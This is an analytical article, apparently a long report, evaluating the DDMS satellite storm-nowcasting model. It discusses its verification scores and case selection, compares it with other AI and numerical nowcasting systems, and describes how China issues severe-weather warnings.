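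"Four-hour forecast" therefore mainly describes how far ahead the images extend. pySTEPS can also produce an image for four hours ahead. Calling a forecast effective at that range requires a minimum score, and there is no agreed value for convective cloud.

Forecasters can also compare successive runs. With a new forecast every 15 minutes, a storm at 18:00 is covered by 16 of them, the first based on images up to 14:00 and the last on images up to 17:45. If the storm appears in run after run, a forecaster has more reason to take it seriously. But the runs share most of their input images and use the same network, so ten that agree are much weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts that agree. Dai and colleagues scored each forecast separately, so their results don't show how much a forecaster would gain by comparing them.

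### When a near miss counts as two errors

Pixel-by-pixel scores penalize forecasts of small storms heavily. Ritvanen, Pulkkinen and colleagues (2024) point out that measures such as CSI are sensitive to location errors in nowcasts of convective rain because the rain areas are so small. A forecast that puts a storm slightly to one side gets a miss where the storm is and a false alarm where the forecast put it.

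A four-hour forecast that most people would call good can still have a low CSI. For example, DDMS might forecast the exact size and shape of a square storm 20 km wide, which covers 25 pixels, but put it 12 km too far east. Only 10 pixels would overlap, leaving 15 misses and 15 false alarms, so the CSI would be 0.25. For a storm moving at 40 km/h, a 12 km error is equivalent to an 18-minute error in arrival time.

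A position error lowers the CSI much less for a large system than for a small one. If a square storm complex 100 km wide is forecast 12 km out of place, 550 of its 625 pixels still overlap, and the CSI is 0.79.

Large systems also count for more because they contain more pixels. A round cloud cluster 200 km across covers about 1,960 pixels, while a round storm 10 km across covers about five. If the team added up pixels over whole images, one such cluster affected the result as much as about 400 small storms. DDMS could then miss nearly all the isolated thunderstorms on a summer afternoon, which often take people by surprise, and still score fairly well if it got the big clusters right.

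COSMO, a group of European weather services that develops forecast models together, describes methods that identify each storm as an object and compare properties such as its centre, area and intensity. Scores from these methods would directly measure how many small storms DDMS catches. Ritvanen and colleagues consider it a weakness that researchers usually average such scores over the whole forecast area.

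The other remedy is to score by neighbourhood. The evaluator smooths or groups the pixels of both maps before comparing them, and typically repeats this with larger and larger neighbourhoods. COSMO calls the fractions skill score the most established method. For every neighbourhood, it compares the share of pixels with a storm in the forecast, f, with the share in the observations, o:

FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²)

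A neighbourhood 48 km wide contains 144 pixels. If the 20 km storm and its misplaced forecast both lie inside it, f and o are both 25/144, and the 12 km error does not lower the score there. Neighbourhoods that contain only part of one or the other still lower the score.

HKUST reports results for DDMS at scales from 4 to 48 km, but does not say which neighbourhood method the team used. A square 48 km wide covers 2,304 square kilometres, about twice the land area of Hong Kong. A good score at this scale means that DDMS can often predict whether there will be a storm in or near a large city, but not that it can predict which district the storm will hit.

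### Two sets of gains

In the preprint, Dai and colleagues report a CSI 17 to 23% higher than the next-best method's. HKUST's announcement of the PNAS paper gives smaller improvements for forecasts two to four hours ahead, of 3 to 16%, averaging 8.26%. The announcement's subtitle gives the improvement at the 48 km scale, which is more than 15%.

These figures may cover different lead times and neighbourhood sizes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. HKUST's range of 3 to 16%, for example, could cover all the scales from 4 to 48 km, with the largest gain at 48 km. The gain would plausibly grow with scale because DDMS generates sharp storms that may be slightly out of place, while another method's storms may blur away. At 4 km, a slightly misplaced storm gets no more hits than no storm at all, and it adds false alarms. At 48 km, the misplaced storm counts as a hit, while a forecast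 with no storm still has a miss.

The comparison may also have become tougher between the preprint and the final paper. HKUST names PredRNN v2, a recurrent neural network, alongside NowcastNet and pySTEPS. If the team added a stronger competitor or improved the settings of an existing one during peer review, the gain over the next-best model would have shrunk.

HKUST also doesn't say whether the 8.26% gain in "accuracy" is relative or absolute, but it is probably relative. If DDMS had a CSI of 0.30 at two to four hours, a relative gain of 8.26% would mean the next-best method scored 0.277. An absolute gain of 8.26 percentage points would mean it scored 0.217, which would put DDMS 38% ahead, well above even the preprint's figures.

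The table shows what each gain would mean in pixels for the June 2022 example, where DDMS caught 512 of 1,000 pixels and had a calculated CSI of 0.382. The calculations assume that all the gains are relative and that the other method marks 852 pixels, as DDMS did.

| Gain in CSI | Reported by | Other method's CSI | Other method's hits | Extra hits for DDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | HKUST | 0.371 | 501 | 11 |
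| 8.26% | HKUST | 0.353 | 483 | 29 |
| 16% | HKUST | 0.329 | 459 | 53 |
| 17% | Dai and colleagues | 0.327 | 456 | 56 |
| 23% | Dai and colleagues | 0.311 | 439 | 73 |

On these assumptions, DDMS detects between 11 and 73 more pixels per 1,000 than its closest competitor and produces that many fewer false alarms. This is a real but modest improvement in a field where progress is slow. Even in a good month, DDMS would miss nearly half of the convective cloud.

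### Two chosen storms

Dai and colleagues also present two cases. The first is from South China on June 16, 2022, during the region's early-summer rainy season. The second is from the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei region on July 29, 2023, when the remains of Typhoon Doksuri brought extreme rain to northern China. HKUST says NowcastNet, PredRNN v2 and pySTEPS all failed to predict the second case accurately four hours ahead, while DDMS was more accurate.

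The northern case was a hard test for a method that only moves clouds, because storms kept forming and dissipating within the moist air that the typhoon had carried north. It was favourable in other respects, because a decaying typhoon is a huge system whose path weather services can usually forecast days ahead, and forecasters already expect heavy rain from it. People in the region therefore needed a four-hour cloud forecast much less than people under a clear sky who are about to be hit by an isolated thunderstorm.

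Cases like these can show things that an average score hides, such as whether the model keeps a storm's shape or loses its coldest cloud tops. They also show that a good four-hour forecast is possible, but not how often it happens. At one forecast every 15 minutes, the 246-day test period had about 23,600 possible starting times. With that many to choose from, a team will find some excellent forecasts even from a mediocre model. The South China case also falls in June 2022, the month when DDMS scored highest.

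Selecting days because a severe storm occurred also favors the model, since a forecast of widespread storms is likely to be at least partly right on such days. We learn little from the case about days when DDMS forecasts a storm complex and no storms form, and those false alarms damage a warning service's credibility. A fairer selection would follow a rule set in advance, such as taking every tenth day of the test, and would include the model's worst failures.

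### From cold cloud to danger on the ground

HKUST's announcement says DDMS can predict dangerous storms, including "Black Rainstorms". Black is Hong Kong's highest rainstorm warning, for rain of more than 70 mm in an hour. But DDMS does not forecast how much rain will fall, and its test scores measure only how well it predicts convective cloud.

The test also relies on the segmentation network for its "truth". The network marks convective cloud in both the real images and the forecasts, and the scores compare the two sets of marks. If the network mistakes an old sheet of ice cloud for an active storm in both, those pixels count as hits, and if it overlooks a young storm in both, no miss is counted. The scores therefore measure how well DDMS predicts what the network will later mark, and leave out most of the network's own mistakes.

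Cloud tops are only loosely related to rainfall, even at the present moment. *New Satellite Algorithm Boosts Real-Time Extreme Rainfall Monitoring from FY-4B Satellite* (2026), from the Aerospace Information Research Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (AIRCAS), explains that most satellite rainfall methods rely heavily on cloud-top temperatures. These temperatures reveal little about the water vapour and vertical air motion below, which determine how much rain reaches the ground.

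A team led by Ji Dabin at the institute tried to supply the missing information with GSPE-DML, an algorithm that combines FY-4B images with CMA-BJ v2.0, a reconstruction of the atmosphere on a 3 km grid. Most training examples are dry and few contain extreme rain, so networks tend to underestimate downpours. To counter this, GSPE-DML continually adjusts the mix of dry, wet and very wet examples, and changes its sampling with the season and the weather.

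Typhoon Doksuri made landfall at about 09:00 UTC on July 28, 2023, the day before the DDMS case. For that time, the algorithm reproduced the intense rain around the eyewall and the weaker rain in the outer bands. The pattern closely matched measurements from rain gauges and a microwave satellite instrument.

Over several seasons, GSPE-DML had a Heidke skill score of 0.52 to 0.62. This score compares the share of correct results with the share expected by chance:

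HSS = (correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

A Heidke score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If rain is rare and the algorithm reports it about as often as it occurs, a Heidke score of 0.52 to 0.62 corresponds to a CSI of roughly 0.35 to 0.45. AIRCAS says the algorithm outperformed several existing rainfall products. So even a strong method, with extra data about the air below the cloud, makes many mistakes about rain that is falling now. DDMS doesn't have that data and has to predict the cloud first.

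The two sources of error add up. Suppose 60% of real convective pixels have heavy rain beneath them. Of the 852 pixels that DDMS marked in the June example, 512 contained convective cloud, and about 307 of these would have had heavy rain. That is 36% of the marked pixels, not counting any false alarms with heavy rain under another kind of cloud. The true share could be higher or lower, and it will vary with the region and season.

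Hail and wind are even harder to predict. Hail has to grow in a strong updraught and then fall through warmer air without melting completely. Damaging gusts often form when evaporating rain cools the air, which then sinks and spreads out along the ground. To measure how well DDMS predicts these dangers, researchers would need to compare its forecasts with rain gauge data, radar, hail reports and wind records over a whole season.

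### How much of the four hours is left

The four hours start at the last satellite image. A full-disc scan takes 15 minutes, and Dai and colleagues report that DDMS needs about eight more to compute a forecast. If the four hours are counted from the start of the last scan, about 23 minutes have passed by the time the forecast is ready.

| Forecast image | Time left when the forecast is ready |
|---|---|
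| 15 minutes | None, 8 minutes too late |
| 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 hour | 37 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 3 hours | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 4 hours | 3 hours 37 minutes |

The forecast's first image is out of date before anyone can see it. The second is nearly out of date by then, and a current radar picture is much more useful for the next few minutes anyway.

A new forecast arrives every 15 minutes, so the last image in the latest one is between 3 hours 22 minutes and 3 hours 37 minutes away, depending on how soon the next forecast is due. In practice, a forecaster could see less far ahead than this, because it takes time to send the satellite data to the ground, process it and display the result.

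FY-4A's faster scan of the region around China would shorten this delay, though it may not cover the whole DDMS forecast area, which extends into Southeast Asia. With a five-minute scan and the same computing time, the last forecast image would be 3 hours and 47 minutes ahead when the forecast is ready. Faster computers or fewer noise-removal steps could save several more minutes. If the team counts the four hours from the end of the scan, the scanning time does not reduce the lead time.

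Losing about 20 minutes matters less than the drop in accuracy towards the end of the forecast. A forecaster who acts on the four-hour image has the most time to respond but relies on the least accurate part of the forecast. Waiting until the same storm appears in a two-hour image gives a more accurate forecast but leaves only about an hour and a half to respond.

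## How does it compare with other nowcasting systems?

DDMS, the research system that probably underlies the storm model, forecasts over a large area at high resolution, four hours ahead. Other systems forecast further ahead, and those that use radar predict rain more directly. Developers tested the systems on different storms, so the published scores don't show which is best. The tests do give a rough idea of how far ahead a forecast can rely on satellite images alone before it needs other information about the atmosphere.

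### SATcast adds a weather forecast

SATcast is the system most similar to DDMS. Both are diffusion models and use the same infrared channel of the same satellite, FY-4A. Unlike DDMS, SATcast also uses a forecast of the surrounding atmosphere (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Skillful Short-Term Forecasting of Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model*). This forecast comes from FuXi, Fudan University's global AI weather model, and contains 13 quantities for each hour, such as wind, humidity and pressure. The SATcast team includes researchers from HKUST, Fudan and the Hong Kong Observatory, the city's weather service.

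SATcast gives up detail in return. It uses one image per hour and pixels of 0.25 degrees, up to 28 km wide, to match FuXi's grid. Each pixel covers the area of more than 40 DDMS pixels. The forecast is a cascade, in which each stage builds on the one before:

1. A first diffusion model takes eight hourly images and the FuXi forecast, and generates images for hours 1 to 4.
2. A second model takes the four latest real images, the four generated ones and more of the FuXi forecast, and generates hours 5 to 8.
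3. For anything later, up to 24 hours, SATcast feeds its own images back in.

The second model starts with the first model's parameters and trains on that model's imperfect output, so it can learn to correct some of the errors. Chen and colleagues also tried generating all eight images at once. That version did worse in the first three hours, probably because errors in the later, harder images interfered with learning the earlier ones.

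The team then removed one input at a time. Without FuXi, SATcast did well for three hours and then deteriorated quickly. Without satellite images, it started badly but held steady, and by hour 12 it was about as good as some of the other reduced versions. In another test, the team shuffled one input between forecasts, so that it no longer matched the weather, and measured how much the error grew. Shuffling the satellite images raised the error most in hours 1 to 3, but by hour 8 shuffling the FuXi data raised it more.

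This makes sense because cloud tops show little about the moisture and winds that will produce the next storms. FuXi can't locate individual thunderstorms, but it can forecast where the air will be moist and the winds will converge. No single FuXi quantity was decisive. Shuffling the values of any one of the most useful, including near-surface temperature, sea-level pressure and humidity higher up, raised the squared error by about 5%.

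On September 14, 2022, Typhoon Nanmadol was strengthening south of Japan. The version without FuXi had lost much of the typhoon's structure by the third hour, and by the eighth it predicted only scattered storms, while the full version still predicted a recognisable typhoon. Typhoons are a favourable case because they are large enough for FuXi to forecast well.

Chen and colleagues tested SATcast on 512 sequences from September to December 2022. Its skill dropped fastest in the first eight hours and more slowly after twelve. For cloud colder than 235 K, its fractions skill score stayed above 0.7 over the 24 hours, while two ordinary neural networks fell below 0.5 after hour 12. For cloud colder than 210 K, SATcast's score stayed above 0.5, which forecasters often treat as the minimum for a useful forecast. The ordinary networks had slightly smaller temperature errors in the first four hours,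 when blurring helped their scores.

The team also used the Gilbert skill score, a version of the CSI that removes the hits expected by chance:

GS = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits)

SATcast's Gilbert score of about 0.45 at 235 K would correspond to a CSI of about 0.51 if cloud this cold covered 15% of the map and SATcast forecast the right amount of it. Of every 1,000 pixels, 150 would then be cold in reality and 150 in the forecast. Chance alone would give 22.5 hits, while a Gilbert score of 0.45 means about 102. This agrees with an earlier version of the study, *Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model* (2025), which reported a CSI of around 0.5 at 240 K, compared with less than 0.3 for assuming that the clouds stay where they are.

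These results suggest that adding a weather forecast could improve the last hour of DDMS's predictions, around the time when SATcast without FuXi began to fail. They don't prove it, because DDMS uses much more detailed images and may get more out of them. Chen and colleagues also promote SATcast for places without conventional weather models, since FuXi is an AI model too. But AI models of this kind normally start from a conventional forecasting centre's analysis of the current atmosphere, so SATcast is not entirely independent of such a centre.

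### The Scripps model: six hours in, six hours out

In January 2026, researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California published a diffusion model for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). One aim was to help plan cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles into suitable clouds to encourage rain. *Deterministic nowcasting of geostationary satellite infrared brightness temperature* (Afzali Gorooh, Delle Monache and colleagues, 2026) uses images from a European Meteosat satellite over the Indian Ocean, in the same 10.8-micrometre channel as DDMS. The model takes in 24 images, one every 15 minutes for six hours, and generates the next 24 at a resolution of 3 km.

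Its main component is a 3D U-Net. An ordinary U-Net shrinks an image in stages to pick out broad patterns, then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The 3D version treats time as a third dimension, so it processes the whole sequence together and never has to feed a predicted image back in as input. SATcast did worse when it generated eight images at once, but the Scripps team used a different network and much shorter time steps, so both findings can be right.

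The network has about 520 million parameters and removes noise in 100 steps. The team trained it on data from July to September of each year from 2017 to 2021 over the Arabian Peninsula. They tested it on the same months of 2022 over the UAE and its surroundings, an area about a thirtieth the size of the DDMS forecast area. The table gives the typical temperature error after subtracting any overall warm or cold bias.

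| Method | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripps diffusion model | 2.5 K | 8 K | 16–17 K |
| 3D U-Net without diffusion | 6 K | 9 K | 16–17 K |
| ConvLSTM | 5.5 K | 11 K | 18 K |
| Moving existing clouds | 8 K | 15.5 K | Over 24 K |

The diffusion model's lead almost disappears by the sixth hour, partly because the team ran it nine times with different random numbers and averaged the results. If reality and the nine runs are all equally plausible futures with variance σ², one run has an average squared error of 2σ², and the average of nine has (1 + 1/9)σ². Averaging therefore cuts the root-mean-square error by about 25%, but it also brings back some of the blur that diffusion is supposed to prevent. An ordinary U-Net is already trained to predict a middle value between possible futures, so it makes sense that the two methods perform similarly by then.

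For cloud colder than 275 K, the Scripps model had a CSI of about 0.88 after 15 minutes and less than 0.6 after three hours. In one case from July 10, 2022, its three-hour image showed a patch of cold cloud roughly where a storm system appeared an hour later. Afzali Gorooh and colleagues suggest that the model may have some ability to anticipate new storms, but one case with the timing off by an hour is weak evidence. They list real-time use as future work.

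Other research supports using diffusion for shorter forecasts. *Score-based diffusion nowcasting of GOES imagery* (2025) describes three diffusion models that predict American satellite images up to three hours ahead from only 20 minutes of input. The best was CorrDiff, which uses diffusion to correct an ordinary forecast, much as DDMS does. Its error was 1 to 2 K lower than that of a U-Net or a forecast that assumes the image won't change.

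### When extra weather data helps less

Extra weather data made less difference in DOP+, a system from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which predicts images for about 100 million square kilometres, five times the area DDMS covers. DOP+ combines six channels from an American geostationary satellite with wind, temperature and humidity from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

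Kimpara and colleagues trained the same network with and without ERA5. The version with ERA5 was slightly better overall at every lead time, but worse for the coldest clouds at longer lead times. The team suspects its training method limited the benefit. They trained DOP+ to predict ten minutes ahead, and the last image is nearly all a network needs for that, so learning to use the winds and humidity would barely improve its predictions. SATcast's first model learned to predict hours 1 to 4 together, which probably made it use FuXi more.

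In one case, DOP+ failed to produce new storms over northern Florida. In others, it wrongly let round, cold clouds grow without dying out and put intense storm-like cloud over the wintry South Atlantic. The team also compared it with MPAS, a global numerical model with a 15 km grid, over 27 days in June and July 2025. DOP+ was generally more accurate for about six hours, but for the coldest cloud tops, MPAS had its largest advantage after hour 4. A finer numerical model might have overtaken DOP+ sooner.

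### Radar and mixed systems

In 2021, the state of the art in radar nowcasting was DGMR, a rain model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that could forecast up to 90 minutes ahead. NowcastNet extended this range to three hours in 2023.

Nvidia's StormScope combines radar, lightning and eight satellite channels (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026, *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*). It uses two linked diffusion models, one to predict satellite images and another that uses those predictions to forecast radar echoes and lightning. StormScope covers the contiguous United States at 3 km resolution and forecasts in ten-minute steps. A two-hour forecast takes about 5.5 minutes on two Nvidia B300 chips.

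The team compared it with the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), the numerical model that supports US National Weather Service forecasters when thunderstorms threaten. They used 929 forecasts from March to August 2025. The scores below are for radar echoes of at least 40 dBZ, which usually mean moderate to heavy rain. The CSI values follow from the reported detection and false alarm rates.

| Lead time | POD, StormScope | POD, WoFS | FAR, StormScope | FAR, WoFS | CSI, StormScope | CSI, WoFS |
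|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 1 hour | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

At 55 dBZ, which indicates very heavy rain or hail, both systems detected at most about 10% of echoes after two hours. Neither had much skill left at three hours, when WoFS was slightly ahead. StormScope was much better than WoFS at predicting storms that developed within 20 minutes of the start, but both struggled with those that formed later. Pathak and colleagues want to add information on the larger-scale weather to extend StormScope's skill beyond two hours. Even with radar and lightning data, they had much the same problem as the SATcast team.

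Forecasters also tried StormScope during a five-week American experiment in spring 2026. In 111 evaluations they gave it a median score of 8 out of 10, and clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, an AI imitation of WoFS. The experiment did not directly compare StormScope with WoFS.

Google has aimed for wider coverage. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) presents Global MetNet, which predicts rain and snow worldwide for the next 12 hours, at about 5 km resolution and every 15 minutes. It combines geostationary images with satellite rain measurements and global numerical forecasts. Google's researchers designed it mainly for countries with few radars, which the Fengyun models are also meant to serve. They call it "operationally ready", which doesn't necessarily mean that a weather service uses it.

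The CMA already had a storm-warning system that uses machine learning. *Progress in Quantitative Applications of Fengyun Meteorological Satellite Observations in Weather Nowcasting* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes SWIPE2.0, which combines FY-4 images with the CMA's numerical forecasts to predict where storms will form and how strong they will be. It forecasts up to two hours ahead, and China's National Meteorological Center uses it in real time. On July 10, 2023, it marked a cloud in Gansu Province for severe convection at 14:30, when the radar had only weak echoes nearby. The cloud brought more than 1 mm of rain between 15:00 and 16:00, and more than 5 mm in some places, but these figures don't show whether the storm became severe.

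Li and colleagues also describe a network that estimates radar echoes from FY-4A images, which the same centre uses where there is no radar. In principle, forecasters could apply such a network to predicted images too. *Snow or rain?* describes a similar system, which predicts FY-4B images with an adapted version of DaYu, a model for predicting satellite images, and then estimates rain and snow from them. The CSI for rain was 0.29 with images predicted one hour ahead and 0.27 with images predicted three hours ahead. Because the score fell so little, most of the error probably came from estimating rain from the images, and better cloud forecasts alone would not have helped much.

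The next table compares the main systems. WoFS is the only one based on physical equations alone.

| System | Input | Region | Pixel and time step | Range | Output | Test | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDMS | 2 h of FY-4A images | China and surroundings | 4 km, 15 min | 4 h | Cloud images, convective cloud | May–August 2022 and 2023 | Research; CMA released a related model |
| SATcast | 8 h of FY-4A images, FuXi forecast | East and Southeast Asia | Up to 28 km, 1 h | 24 h | Cloud images | September–December 2022 | Research |
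| Scripps model | 6 h of Meteosat images | UAE and surroundings | 3 km, 15 min | 6 h | Cloud images | July–September 2022 | Research |
| DOP+ | GOES images, ERA5 | Much of the Americas and nearby oceans | 11 km, 10 min | 6 h | Satellite images in six channels | June–July 2025 | Research |
| StormScope | 1 h of satellite, radar and lightning data | Contiguous US | 3 km, 10 min | 3 h in tests | Satellite images, radar echoes, lightning | March–August 2025 | Tried by forecasters in 2026 |
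| WoFS | Satellite and radar data | US areas about 900 km wide | 3 km, 5 min | 3 h in tests | Simulated storms | Same forecasts as StormScope | Supports US forecasters |
| Global MetNet | Satellite data, numerical forecasts | World | 5 km, 15 min | 12 h | Rain and snow | Radar and satellite measurements | "Operationally ready" |
| SWIPE2.0 | FY-4 images, CMA forecasts | China and surroundings | Not given | 2 h | Storm occurrence and strength | Not given | In use at the CMA |

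### Was DDMS the first to reach four hours?

Dai and colleagues write that DDMS achieves "for the first time, effective convection nowcasting up to 4 hours". The claim depends on the broad coverage, accuracy and fine resolution they mention in the same sentence, because earlier forecasts of storms, rain and cloud images had already reached four hours.

The High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), an American numerical model with a 3 km grid, was in routine use years before DDMS and forecasts rain and radar echoes well beyond four hours. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), which introduced StormCast, Nvidia's AI imitation of HRRR, gives a 12-hour example in which both models tracked two storm systems about 600 km east across the southern United States. The systems were already large and mature when the forecast began, which made them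 much easier to predict than a new thunderstorm.

An earlier AI model had also forecast more than four hours ahead. Chen and colleagues credit Google's MetNet-3, from 2023, with skilful forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. MetNet-3 predicts rain and other weather and also draws on numerical forecasts, while DDMS uses only satellite images.

The closest precedent may be a Chinese model by Xia and colleagues, described in a review by Li and colleagues. It predicts satellite cloud images up to four hours ahead, for use at solar power stations. It was reliable for the first two hours, with a correlation of nearly 0.9 between predicted and observed cloud cover. The journal received the review in February 2024, about two months before the first version of the DDMS study appeared, so the model is probably older than DDMS. But Xia's model predicted hourly cloud cover and was not designed to identify dangerous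 storms.

DaYu, also from 2024, predicts cloud images 12 hours ahead. Chen and colleagues found that its images became too smooth after three hours and lost the details of typhoons. They call SATcast the first deep learning model to forecast satellite images accurately beyond eight hours, although they credit DaYu with a skilful range of 12 hours. Both statements could be true, depending on how sharp an image must be to count as accurate.

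DDMS may therefore be the first AI system to predict convective cloud four hours ahead from satellite images alone over such a large area at a resolution of 4 km and 15 minutes. That is a respectable achievement, but a much narrower one than being the first to reach four hours. Even the narrower claim depends on what counts as "effective", and Dai and colleagues set no minimum score for that.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

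The CSI values for SATcast, DDMS and StormScope are not comparable, so they are not a safe basis for ranking the systems. SATcast scored about 0.5 over a whole day, DDMS scored 0.40 in its best month, and StormScope scored 0.35 at two hours.

The systems predict different events. Over ground at 300 K, the Scripps threshold of 275 K picks out all cloud tops above about 4 km, including many harmless ones. SATcast's thresholds of 235 K and 210 K correspond to heights of 10 km and 14 km. DDMS uses a network to mark convective cloud, while StormScope predicts radar echoes, which cover smaller areas than cold cloud and change faster. *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction* (Mukhalela, Viriri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 studies and found that differences in reported performance often reflect the choice of event as much as improvements in method.

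Common events are also easier to hit by luck. If an event covers a share b of the map, a random forecast covering the same share has an expected CSI of about b / (2 − b). That is 0.015 when b is 3% and 0.18 when b is 30%. Widespread cold cloud in a season or region therefore raises the score even if the forecast is no better. Chen and colleagues used the Gilbert score for this reason.

Large pixels can remove the hardest storms from a test. A storm 20 km wide, with its top at 210 K, could fall inside a single SATcast pixel, which is 28 km wide. If the rest of the pixel were bare ground at 300 K, the average temperature would be about 253 K. At a threshold of 235 K, the pixel would be too warm to count as a storm, so a forecast that missed the storm wouldn't be penalized. DDMS would be scored on the same storm in about 25 pixels.

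StormScope's scoring was also more lenient, because Pathak and colleagues widened every forecast and observed echo to a neighbourhood of 33 km before comparing them. A forecast that places a 20 km storm 12 km too far east has a CSI of 0.25 when scored pixel by pixel at 4 km, but about 0.6 with this widening. StormScope still scored only 0.35 at two hours, which is better evidence that intense rain is hard to predict than that StormScope is worse than DDMS.

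The season of each test also affects the comparison. DDMS was tested on two East Asian summers, while the SATcast test ran from autumn into early winter. The Scripps team ran its test over a mostly dry region in its hottest months. The StormScope test used days that meteorologists had picked for their severe-weather potential.

Percentage gains over another system don't carry over to other data either. Dai and colleagues found that NowcastNet was about as good as pySTEPS over four hours of Fengyun images, and sometimes worse. On American radar data, for which it was designed, NowcastNet was slightly better than StormScope for moderate and heavy rain, while StormScope was better for the most intense rain in the first 100 minutes. DDMS's gain over NowcastNet on satellite images therefore doesn't show that it would beat NowcastNet on radar data. Google's researchers say that Global MetNet is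 more skilful in regions with little data than the best numerical models are in the United States, but that comparison involves different weather as well as different systems.

### What a fair comparison would need

The StormScope test is a good example of how to do part of a fair comparison. Pathak and colleagues gave StormScope and WoFS the same start times, areas and target times, and corrected a known bias in WoFS that would have lowered its scores. They ran NowcastNet with its developers' own code. Because NowcastNet predicts rain and StormScope predicts radar echoes, they compared equally rare values of each, such as the top 0.1%. However, StormScope's own developers ran the test, so they had a stake in the result that an independent team would not have.

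To test the storm model, such a team could use a full year of images from the satellite that now supplies the model's data. DDMS, SATcast and the Fengyun version of DaYu would all have to forecast the same times and places, without having trained on images from that year. The team should also test simple methods, such as assuming the clouds stay unchanged, and the CMA's best high-resolution numerical model. It could then average the finer forecasts to SATcast's grid for one comparison and score DDMS at its full 4 km resolution for another.

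The comparison should show results for each hour separately, at several thresholds and neighbourhood sizes, and separate new storms from existing ones. Lead time should be measured from when a forecast is ready, because SATcast takes about ten minutes to compute one, slightly longer than DDMS. Radar and rain gauges should provide a second check.

Chen and colleagues have published SATcast's code, and Fengyun images are free to download. Dai and colleagues promised in their preprint to release the code and trained parameters of DDMS. Outsiders could use those to test the research system, but only the CMA can supply forecasts from the model it released in October.

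## How does a prediction become a warning, in China and abroad?

A predicted cloud image protects people only if a forecaster uses it to issue a warning and people act on that warning. In China, NSMC processes the satellite data and sends the results to forecasters at the National Meteorological Center and in provincial, city and county weather offices. The forecasters compare the results with radar, rain gauges and numerical forecasts, then decide whether to warn. China's Meteorology Law allows only the weather service's own stations to issue severe-weather warnings to the public, so a university with a good storm model depends on these forecasters to issue warnings.

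### Four colours

Chinese weather warnings use four colours, rising in severity from blue through yellow and orange to red. Each hazard has its own scale. At 06:00 on August 26, 2026, the National Meteorological Center issued a yellow warning for rainstorms and a blue one for severe convection, according to 央视新闻's *暴雨+强对流双预警齐发 部分地区将有10级以上雷暴大风* (2026). The blue warning covered parts of many regions, from the northeast to the far south, for 24 hours from 08:00. The center forecast hail or winds of force 8 and above (at least 17 m/s) in some places, and more than 20 mm of rain in an hour in others.

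People learn from a warning like this that a storm may hit their region that day, but not whether or when it will hit their town. Local weather offices issue their own warnings for smaller areas, usually much nearer the time.

Warnings also include instructions. The National Meteorological Center's *强对流天气预警* (2026), a blue warning from June 20, advised local governments to prepare for downpours, lightning and high winds. It said boats should return to harbour or take another route, and pedestrians should keep away from billboards.

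The warnings then go out through the National Early Warning Release System, which has national, provincial, city and county levels. *Building and Implementing a New LLM-Powered Paradigm for Meteorological Disaster Warning Dissemination* (Wang, 2025) describes how the system distributes them as text, images, voice messages and short videos, including on the video apps Douyin and Kuaishou. For high-level warnings, every province follows a "call and respond" rule (叫应), under which the weather office contacts the responsible officials directly and they confirm receipt. The system can reach emergency officials within one minute, according to People's Daily's *这两个天气预报数据里,有岁月静好的"密码"* (2026). Faster delivery can therefore add very little warning time, and most of any further gain has to come from forecasters deciding earlier.

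### 48 minutes and four hours

China's official warnings of severe convection came an average of 48 minutes ahead in 2025, up from 38 minutes in 2020, according to China Daily's *Strides in weather forecasting* (2026). The average was 43 minutes in 2024, according to Southern Weekly's *"提前一小时预警局地强天气"难在哪？* (2026). In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of one hour's warning for local severe weather in a plan that runs to 2035. If the average warning time keeps rising by two minutes a year, the average rate from 2020 to 2025, it will reach one hour in 2031.

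The CMA says that the storm model extends warning lead time to four hours, five times the official average of 48 minutes. But that average measures how early forecasters were willing to issue a public warning, while the four hours is how far ahead the last cloud image in each forecast reaches, whether or not that image is accurate.

The CMA publishes its average warning time without explaining how it counts storms that hit with no warning. Suppose forecasters warn of eight storms 60 minutes ahead and miss two others. The average is 60 minutes if the CMA leaves out the misses and 48 minutes if it counts each miss as zero.

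A warning can also come early but be for the wrong danger. More than an hour before a tornado in Hubei Province on July 6, 2026, forecasters issued an orange rainstorm warning and mentioned thunderstorm winds, according to 中华网's *强对流天气究竟能提前多久预警 48分钟平均提前量背后的挑战* (2026). A rainstorm warning would not have told people to shelter from a tornado. Direct tornado warnings are still very difficult.

Zheng Yongguang, chief scientist of the CMA's severe convection team, told Southern Weekly in June 2026 that forecasters can now make fairly accurate local forecasts up to three hours ahead. They are more confident at shorter lead times, but those give people less time to act. Zheng also repeated the one-hour goal for 2035, five months after the CMA had publicised DDMS, so he doesn't seem to expect the model's four-hour cloud forecasts to produce four-hour warnings.

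The storm model could still make warnings somewhat earlier. In an invented example, a thunderstorm hits a county at 18:00. Soon after 14:00, the model predicts convective cloud over the county and its neighbours at 18:00, which is too vague for a public warning. The first strong radar echo appears at 16:50. A forecaster who is busy elsewhere notices the echo, checks it and issues a warning at 17:12, 48 minutes ahead of the storm. A forecaster who has been watching the area since 14:00 might be sure enough to issue the warning by 17:00, an hour ahead. The model would have added 12 minutes, the same gain China plans to make between 2025 and 2035.

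### When does it pay to act on an uncertain forecast?

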